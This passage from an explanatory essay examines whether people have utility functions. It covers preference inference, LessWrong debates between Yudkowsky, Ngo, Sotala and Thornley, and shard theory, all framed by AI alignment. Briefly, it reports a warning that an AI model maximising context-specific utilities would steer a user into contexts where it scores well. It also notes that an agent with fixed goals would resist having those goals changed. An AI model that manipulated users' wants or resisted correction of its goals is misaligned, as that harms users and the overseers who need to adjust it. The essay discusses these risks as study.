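| One of six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| The best-value rental property of three | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The cognitive model beat the logit rule every time, but it did worse than the rival on districts and no better on cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets of cars to train their networks properly.

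The voting districts allowed a more direct test of the inferred utilities, because people had also ranked six larger sets of districts from most to least compact. The cognitive model's utilities put about 81% of pairs in the same order as these rankings, compared with 64% for the rival and 58% for the logit rule. The rival predicted individual choices better than the cognitive model, but was much worse at recovering the ranking behind them. Picking a decision model only by how well it predicts choices may therefore lead an observer to infer the wrong utilities.

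Allowing for a known kind of error brought choices and rankings closer together, which gives some support to the corrected reading. But people were judging how compact shapes were, and compactness is much easier to put on a single scale than a career is. All the models also assumed that people have a stable utility function, so the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar question about AI language models. The researchers knew which preferences they had intended each language model to have, but they predicted new choices better by fitting preferences and errors together than by keeping the intended preferences and fitting only the errors. The language models may really have had somewhat different preferences, or the description of their errors may have been too simple and the fitted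 preferences made up for what it left out. We can't tell which from predictions alone, and the same would be true of people.

#### People who are still learning

Maria might also choose badly because she doesn't yet know what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning them, such as a person who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers.

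They first assumed only that her choices improve, so that her average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how much she values the others. For example, once she watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell from her choices whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

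They then assumed that she follows the logit rule, using estimates of her utilities that become more accurate over time. She still chooses comedies occasionally, and how often depends on how much she likes them. If she settles into choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and her sensitivity is 1, then her utility for thrillers is 1 higher than for comedies. An observer who knows her sensitivity can recover her utilities from such frequencies, apart from an arbitrary zero point.

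Her less favoured choices therefore reveal how strong her preferences are, but only if the logit rule describes those choices correctly. If she watches a comedy once a week because her sister is visiting, the same calculation gives a precise answer that does not measure the strength of her preferences.

### Whether there is a utility function to infer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better decision models would solve only part of the problem, because a utility function may be the wrong way to represent what people value.

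Some of their objections are about the form of the function. Inverse reinforcement learning usually adds up a separate reward for each moment. Such a sum can't easily represent Maria's wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the promises she has made. A utility function over her whole history can represent it, but unless it is restricted further, such a function can fit any behaviour, even that of the creature that just twitches on the ground.

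They also object that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete. Someone might be unable to rank staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

An observer who used the logit rule would easily miss this. Suppose Maria picks teaching half the time and management half the time. By the logit rule, the two have equal utility. If we add a small bonus to the teaching salary, she should now pick teaching more than half the time. But suppose she is still split evenly between management and teaching with the bonus, although she always takes the bonus when the choice is between teaching with it and teaching without it. Then

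u(teaching) = u(management) = u(teaching with the bonus) > u(teaching)

which is impossible. No utility function fits, and treating her choices as noise around one would hide the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences of this sort, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of what people prefer.

Another objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. If we know only that Maria prefers teaching to management, we can't tell whether she would like to work for a charity. She might if she prefers teaching because she wants to be useful, but she probably wouldn't if she prefers it for the long summer holidays. A utility function could include usefulness and holidays as separate features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps, but they point out that judging whether something is useful itself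 takes complicated reasoning, such as working out what another person is trying to do.

They propose that people decide in three stages. Maria would first judge her plans separately on each thing she cares about, such as usefulness, money and family. She would then try to weigh these against each other, which might leave some plans unranked. Finally, she would choose using whatever ranking she had reached. This resembles Krantz and Kunreuther's account of goals. It is still a proposal, and someone who tried to infer all three stages from choices alone would have even more ways to explain each choice than someone who inferred a planner and a utility function.

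Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within a given context, so a local utility function can represent their preferences in that context. This is close to the local reading. At work, Maria may have a clear rate at which she would trade pay for shorter shifts, even if she has no such rate for trading either for time with her sister.

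They warn against giving an AI assistant a separate utility function for each context and having it maximise the total. Such an assistant would raise its total by moving Maria into contexts where it could score highly, for example by persuading her to ask for things that are easy to provide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related problem. If interacting with an AI system changes what people want, getting what they asked for can't show whether the system served their wishes or shaped them.

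## What alignment researchers have argued about human goals

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An AI that serves a person needs some account of what that person wants, and researchers have argued since at least 2010 about whether a utility function can provide it. They also use human goals as evidence about AI. If people can plan well without one fixed goal, perhaps a capable AI can too. Most of the debate took place on the forum LessWrong, and it relies more on arguments and thought experiments than on new data.

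### A hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* with *coherent extrapolated volition* in mind, a plan for an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The AI needs a coherent starting point, and people's choices don't seem coherent. Muehlhauser suggested that people violate the axioms because the brain's three controllers (Pavlovian, model-free and model-based) assign different values to options and all affect the choice. If people would disown the first two on reflection, the AI could start from the model-based controller alone. At first glance, he thought he would disown those two himself, since they evolved mainly because they need little computation.

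He called the idea only a little promising, because nobody knew how the brain combined the three sets of values or whether the controllers influenced each other before that happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, distrusted the suggestion to keep only the coherent part of human motivation because it was so convenient. It would make the problem much easier, but he thought people would then find that love and friendship had been in the other two parts. One reader reported from introspection that the part of his mind that does arithmetic seemed willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten. His objection seemed to come from his Pavlovian controller, the part that avoids unpleasant things. If he was right, an AI that ignored this controller would also ignore his objection to mass killing.

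Another reader asked where the model-based controller gets its goals, which seems to be a serious difficulty. A rat that learns its cheese is poisoned can infer that pressing the lever now leads to illness, but it doesn't infer that illness is bad. If the simpler systems supply that judgement, we can't discard them and keep the controller's values.

The proposal also works only if the inconsistencies come from outside deliberate thought. Some may, since the word "die" in the disease problem might trigger a Pavlovian reaction. But people who make Allais's choices usually haven't faced those lotteries before, so they have no stored values for them, and some still defend their choices after reading the argument against them. The car buyer's circular preferences also arise while she is deliberating.

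### Sotala's case against utility functions

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala accepted that some enormously complicated utility function could model a person's preferences, but questioned whether thinking this way helps. He thought it suited the design of an AI, which ought to have stable preferences, but misled people about each other. He quoted a 1995 complaint that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change, or what happens while someone deliberates.

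As an alternative, he describes *decision field theory*, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves from one possible consequence to another. Each consequence adds weight to an option, and the person chooses when one option is far enough ahead.

Suppose Maria is deciding whether to teach or stay on the ward. Each thought has a 60% chance of favouring teaching and a 40% chance of favouring the ward, and all her thoughts count equally. She decides when one option is a certain number of thoughts ahead. Her chance of choosing teaching is then:

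| Lead she needs | If she starts neutral | If the ward starts one thought ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 thoughts | 69% | 42% |
| 3 thoughts | 77% | 61% |
| 4 thoughts | 84% | 73% |

Her initial leaning usually keeps her on the ward if she decides quickly, but she usually chooses teaching if she demands a bigger lead before deciding. The theory therefore explains why people favour the status quo under time pressure, which a list of utilities alone doesn't.

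Maria's payoffs stay the same throughout, though, so this is a theory of how someone with fixed utilities could make variable choices. Sotala conceded that one could treat the process as a result of limited computing power and ask what she would choose without the limits. But he thought the theory was unrealistic in assuming that payoffs never change.

A commenter defended simple utility models because they make good predictions in economics, such as that rent control causes housing shortages. Sotala agreed that the models can be a useful simplification. But many such predictions only require people to buy less of something when its price rises, and even a shopper with no preferences does that on average. Someone who splits $10 at random between apples and everything else spends an average of $5 on apples, which buys five apples at $1 each but only two and a half at $2.

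### What is a human utility function defined over?

In a written conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky what a person's utility function is defined over, meaning what kinds of things it gives numbers to. Yudkowsky didn't name any. He recommended that Ngo look at agents, including people, whose choices supposedly couldn't obey expected utility, and work out how to pump money from them, repeating the exercise a few dozen times.

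Ngo asked about someone whose sense of honour leads her to turn down money. Yudkowsky said that honour might help her reach some goal, or it might be something that optimising for other outcomes would never have produced. Ngo objected that people often don't see such concepts as a means to anything. One example is the instinct not to kill, even though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky replied that this showed only how poorly people understand their own planning. In his sense, expected utility is present whenever a mind weights different paths through time and plans accordingly, even if the person couldn't describe the weights, just as people can count sheep correctly without knowing why 2 + 2 = 4.

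Yudkowsky is right that people needn't be aware of their utility function. But if they aren't, an observer has to infer its weights from what they do, which makes Ngo's question more important.

Suppose Maria refuses to exaggerate her experience on an application form. If she is honest only to protect her reputation, she will exaggerate when she is sure nobody will find out. If she wants fewer lies in the world, she will tell one lie to prevent two. If she refuses in both cases, a utility function can still fit her choices, provided it gives a low value to the outcome "Maria lies now". But an observer who can add an outcome like this after every failed prediction can explain any choice, as Shah pointed out about utility functions over whole histories.

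#### The moon landing as evidence

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped people to run around the savanna, yet they also went to the moon. He argued that human behaviour has a simple coherent structure, and that simple structures carry over to circumstances very different from those that produced them.

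Ngo wanted predictions that people had made from the theory in advance. Yudkowsky said these were rare because common sense already covers what the theory predicts. For example, if someone wants money and a new regulation blocks one way of making it, the theory predicts that they will look for another way. He did make one advance prediction, that an AI system trained until it solves many novel problems will usually weigh outcomes and the paths to them roughly as the theory describes. Ngo answered that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this.

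The Apollo programme is excellent evidence that people can plan, but little evidence about whether they have utility functions. Its engineers kept the same goal for years and changed their methods when something failed. A person with circular preferences among cars could still design a rocket engine. People who follow prospect theory also weigh outcomes and possibilities, so they can plan a moon landing too. And the programme employed thousands of people who presumably wanted different things, so it could pursue one goal consistently even if none of them did.

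Yudkowsky's claim can be read loosely or strictly. The loose version is that people want some things more than others and favour plans that will probably get them what they want. People plainly satisfy this version, but the blue-minimizing robot does not, so the claim could have been false of people. The strict version is that one set of utilities, multiplied by one set of probabilities, determines all of Maria's plans. To test this, we would decide which outcomes count as different, estimate her utilities from some of her choices and use them to predict the rest. No participant in Dembo and colleagues' two experiments fitted expected utility perfectly, so the strict version is false as an exact claim about people. It might be roughly true, but Yudkowsky didn't say how large an error would refute it.

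One reader of the conversation later suggested a clearer test, using bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back, which wastes energy if it does both at once. The reader predicted that at any given time we could assign values to the chemicals so that the cell suppresses reactions that lose value. If biologists found an exception and no hidden benefit to explain it, this would count strongly against the theory. A comparable test for people would be to look for cases where someone spends time or money and ends up back where they started, then check whether they gained anything from it.

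### From money pumps to utility functions

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on how people behave. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. One example is paying to make a series of trades that leaves the agent with what it had at the start.

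A less obvious example involves Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves:

| Purchase | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Liver transplant for a child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each save three lives. He could have saved 30 people with the same money. If no rearrangement of his budget would save more people, his choices must fit a single price per life, apart from complications with purchases too large for the budget. He doesn't need a price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 per life, rejects everything over $600,000 and sees no options in between, any price in that range fits his choices.

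The story comes from an experiment published in 2000. The argument shows what Robert must do to save as many lives as possible, but most participants were angry with him for even considering whether to spend the money on something else.

The essay also tries to show that someone who makes Allais's choices can lose money. Suppose Maria prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky shows her a switch set to A and says he will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A would give her $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move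 the switch back and ends up two pennies poorer than if she had left it alone.

As with the simple money pump, this works only if Maria doesn't look ahead. If she knows she would move the switch back after tails, she has no reason to pay to move it. She then loses nothing, although she would have preferred a switch that stayed at B.

Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He thinks Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the real theorem that supports expected utility.

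#### Doing without independence

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can give up the axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. It favours *ergodicity economics*, which works out how an agent should evaluate a gamble from the way its wealth changes over time.

Suppose a coin toss raises Maria's savings by 50% on heads and cuts them by 40% on tails. On average she gains 5%. But if she keeps betting everything and gets one head and one tail, $100 becomes $150 and then $90. Over many tosses, her savings will almost certainly shrink by about 5% per toss, so she should refuse the bet if she cares about long-run growth.

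For gambles like this, the growth rule ranks options exactly as expected utility does when u is the logarithm of wealth, so it doesn't conflict with a utility function. But if each toss instead adds or subtracts a fixed number of dollars, she follows the rule by ranking options by average gain, which corresponds to a different u. An observer who didn't know which process she thought she was in might mistake a sensible rule for inconsistency.

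A person who gives up independence can also avoid the switch trick by ranking whole plans and sticking to the best one. Maria would pay a penny to move the switch to B, then leave it there after tails. But she would then be turning down a certain $1 million that she would accept if offered the same choice without the coin toss. Whether this is irrational depends on whether it is reasonable to let what could have happened earlier affect a choice.

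### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves the claim that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't cover dominated strategies. The theorems about accepting bets that guarantee a loss restrict a person's beliefs but not her preferences. Wald's theorem does cover dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

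Completeness is the weakest part of the argument, because Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes it when arguing for the theorem's other three axioms. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, the arguments for those axioms may not apply to it either.

Suppose Maria has a teaching place with a $1,000 grant. She can't rank it against the café, and she can't rank the café against a teaching place without the grant. She accepts an offer to trade her place for the café, then another to trade the café for the teaching place without the grant. She has lost $1,000, although neither trade went against her preferences.

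But nothing forced her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the place with the grant, she won't accept the same place without it, so she keeps the café. If she knows what offers are coming and can reason ahead, this policy never requires her to act against her preferences. She would give up the grant only if some later option was no worse than what she had. A forbidden option can't be better than a permitted one, because the permitted one would then also be worse than what she gave up, and so forbidden too.

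Gustafsson objects that the place with the grant is gone by the time of the second offer. Maria is then choosing between the café and a teaching place, and he sees no reason why an option she can no longer have should matter. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced AI systems will do, not claiming that rationality requires it. An AI might well follow the policy because it prevents losses.

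Thornley's reply seems right as a claim about what agents will do. It also seems natural for a person to remember the grant and feel foolish accepting the place without it. As a result, Maria can be safe from this kind of exploitation even though no utility function over the three options captures her preferences. Whether she will accept the teaching place without the grant depends on what she has turned down, so a function could fit her choices only if it also took her history into account.

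#### What agents should do and what people do

Even a perfect argument that dominated strategies are irrational wouldn't show that people avoid them. When Tversky and Kahneman gave participants a pair of decisions about gains and losses, most chose a dominated combination. The argument would imply that these participants should change something, but it wouldn't show that a utility function describes what they did.

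A commenter on Sotala's post asked why, if people don't have utility functions, nobody on the forum had become rich by money-pumping them. His answer was that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. This protects their money, but it also means that exploitation rarely teaches them to make their preferences coherent. Maria could have circular preferences among careers her whole life and never meet anyone who offers to trade one career for another.

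The argument is stronger when someone repeatedly loses money through an inconsistency and notices. If Maria pays a deposit on café premises every time she visits her sister, and loses it every time she goes back to work, she has a good reason to make up her mind about the café. Doing so would make her choices about the café more consistent, but it wouldn't necessarily affect how she chooses between free time and salary.

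### Planning without one overall goal

Yudkowsky has described human intelligence as the ability to follow chains of consequences from one area of life to another. For example, a good chess move can win a game, the game can win a tournament, the prize money can buy a car, and the car can be used to fetch milk from the supermarket. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), agrees that people can do this but denies that it requires a single fixed goal that governs all their behavior.

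Nostalgebraist criticizes the view that an agent has a "wrapper", an outer process that decides when to use each of the agent's abilities, such as playing chess or guessing what others are thinking, to serve a final goal. On this view, nothing the agent learns while using its abilities can change the goal. People don't seem to work like this. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change, whereas an agent with a fixed goal would try to prevent it.

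Some people, for example, have children partly because they expect parenthood to make them value things they don't value now. Little Timmy, in Alexander's thought experiment, would refuse to press a button that removed his wish to be an astronaut, but these parents choose something that they expect to change their wishes, without knowing exactly how.

In a later discussion, nostalgebraist said that when people's choices fit decision theory, they are using one of their abilities. They can compare two mortgages by expected cost without running the rest of their lives that way. This is close to the local reading, and it explains why someone could do well in a budget experiment and still have no ranking of careers.

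One reader replied that people do have a fixed goal, to stay healthy and alive. They reliably look for food, warmth and safety, and it is very hard to talk them out of it. Another reader pointed out that people sometimes starve themselves for a cause. Survival is clearly a strong and stable goal, but it doesn't determine most deliberate choices. Maria, for example, would have enough to eat as a teacher, a manager or a café owner.

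A defender of a fixed utility function might also say that Maria's deeper goals stay the same while her plans change. She may have become a nurse at 20 to be useful, and want to teach at 35 for the same reason. We could check by asking what would make her abandon each plan. If she would have left nursing if she thought it was useless, and would drop teaching for the same reason, the deeper goal explains both. If she came to care about teaching only after helping at a homework club, and would now keep doing it even if she learned it did little good, her goals have changed.

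An answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that learning systems have a spread of possible goals, that which goals matter depends on the situation, and that the spread changes as the system encounters new situations.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a more detailed account of this kind in 2022. In *shard theory*, a person's values are influences on decisions, called *shards*, that become active in some contexts and not in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains how a shard might form. Someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend. Over time, this produces a friendship shard that, in similar situations, favours plans involving friends.

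Filan (2023), in an interview with Pope, contrasts an AI that ruthlessly optimises one utility function with one that has a mishmash of desires that depend on context. Shard theory describes people as having such a mishmash and uses this to make predictions about AI.

Suppose Maria always gives her teaching plan a score of 5 and her café plan a score of 3 plus whatever her family shard adds. When she is with her sister, the shard adds 3, so the café wins 6 to 5. At work it adds 1, so teaching wins 5 to 4. In both places she considers where each plan would lead and ranks them, but the rankings differ.

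*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), by the forum writer DragonGod, uses shard theory to argue that neither people nor other animals have permanent final goals. Fear, play and friendship all helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people value friendship for its own sake, not as a way of having more descendants. DragonGod takes this as evidence that a process that selects for one goal tends to produce creatures with many values. This counts against the idea that people want what evolution selected for, but it is weaker evidence against a utility function, which can give weight to friendship, play and safety together. DragonGod's claim that the weights change with context is more important for our question.

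DragonGod quotes Turner's view that utility is a measuring stick that people find useful in some situations. If Maria wants both a dog and a holiday, working out how much of one she would give up for the other helps her avoid wasting money that could have gone towards either. But this doesn't give her one utility function for every context. A commenter replying to DragonGod added that agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the things they care about most, without needing or wanting to become utility maximisers overall.

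Another commenter thought that people fall short of coherence because evolution had little time to adapt them to civilisation, and expected people to build AI systems that are much more coherent. DragonGod asked in response whether the commenter would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser with a simple goal. Most people would probably refuse. But their refusal would be stronger evidence that they don't have a simple goal than that they don't have a utility function, because someone with a complicated utility function would also refuse to have it replaced.

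Critics also dispute shard theory's account of the brain. Pope and Turner assume that most brain circuits start out largely random and learn from experience, but twin studies suggest that genes explain some of the differences between people's biases. Defenders answer that genes could influence how a brain learns without specifying what it learns. They may be right, and the theory's claim about context could still hold even if some values were innate.

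A more serious problem for shard theory is that nobody has precisely defined a shard. One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move between shards, and noted that an answer would probably require a mathematical description. Without such a description, a theorist could explain every reversal by saying that a different shard was active. Ngo's demand for advance predictions therefore applies to shard theory as much as to expected utility.

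Shard theory could meet this demand by predicting choices from people's histories. Suppose two trainee teachers say they care equally about their pupils and their free time, but one has often had grateful pupils after school and the other mainly during lessons. The theory predicts that, if offered extra work, the first will be more willing to take on an after-school club and the second to take on another class. If researchers recorded the histories first and the choices matched, this would be good evidence for shards. If the choices depended only on what the trainees said they cared about, a single set of values that applies everywhere would be the better explanation.
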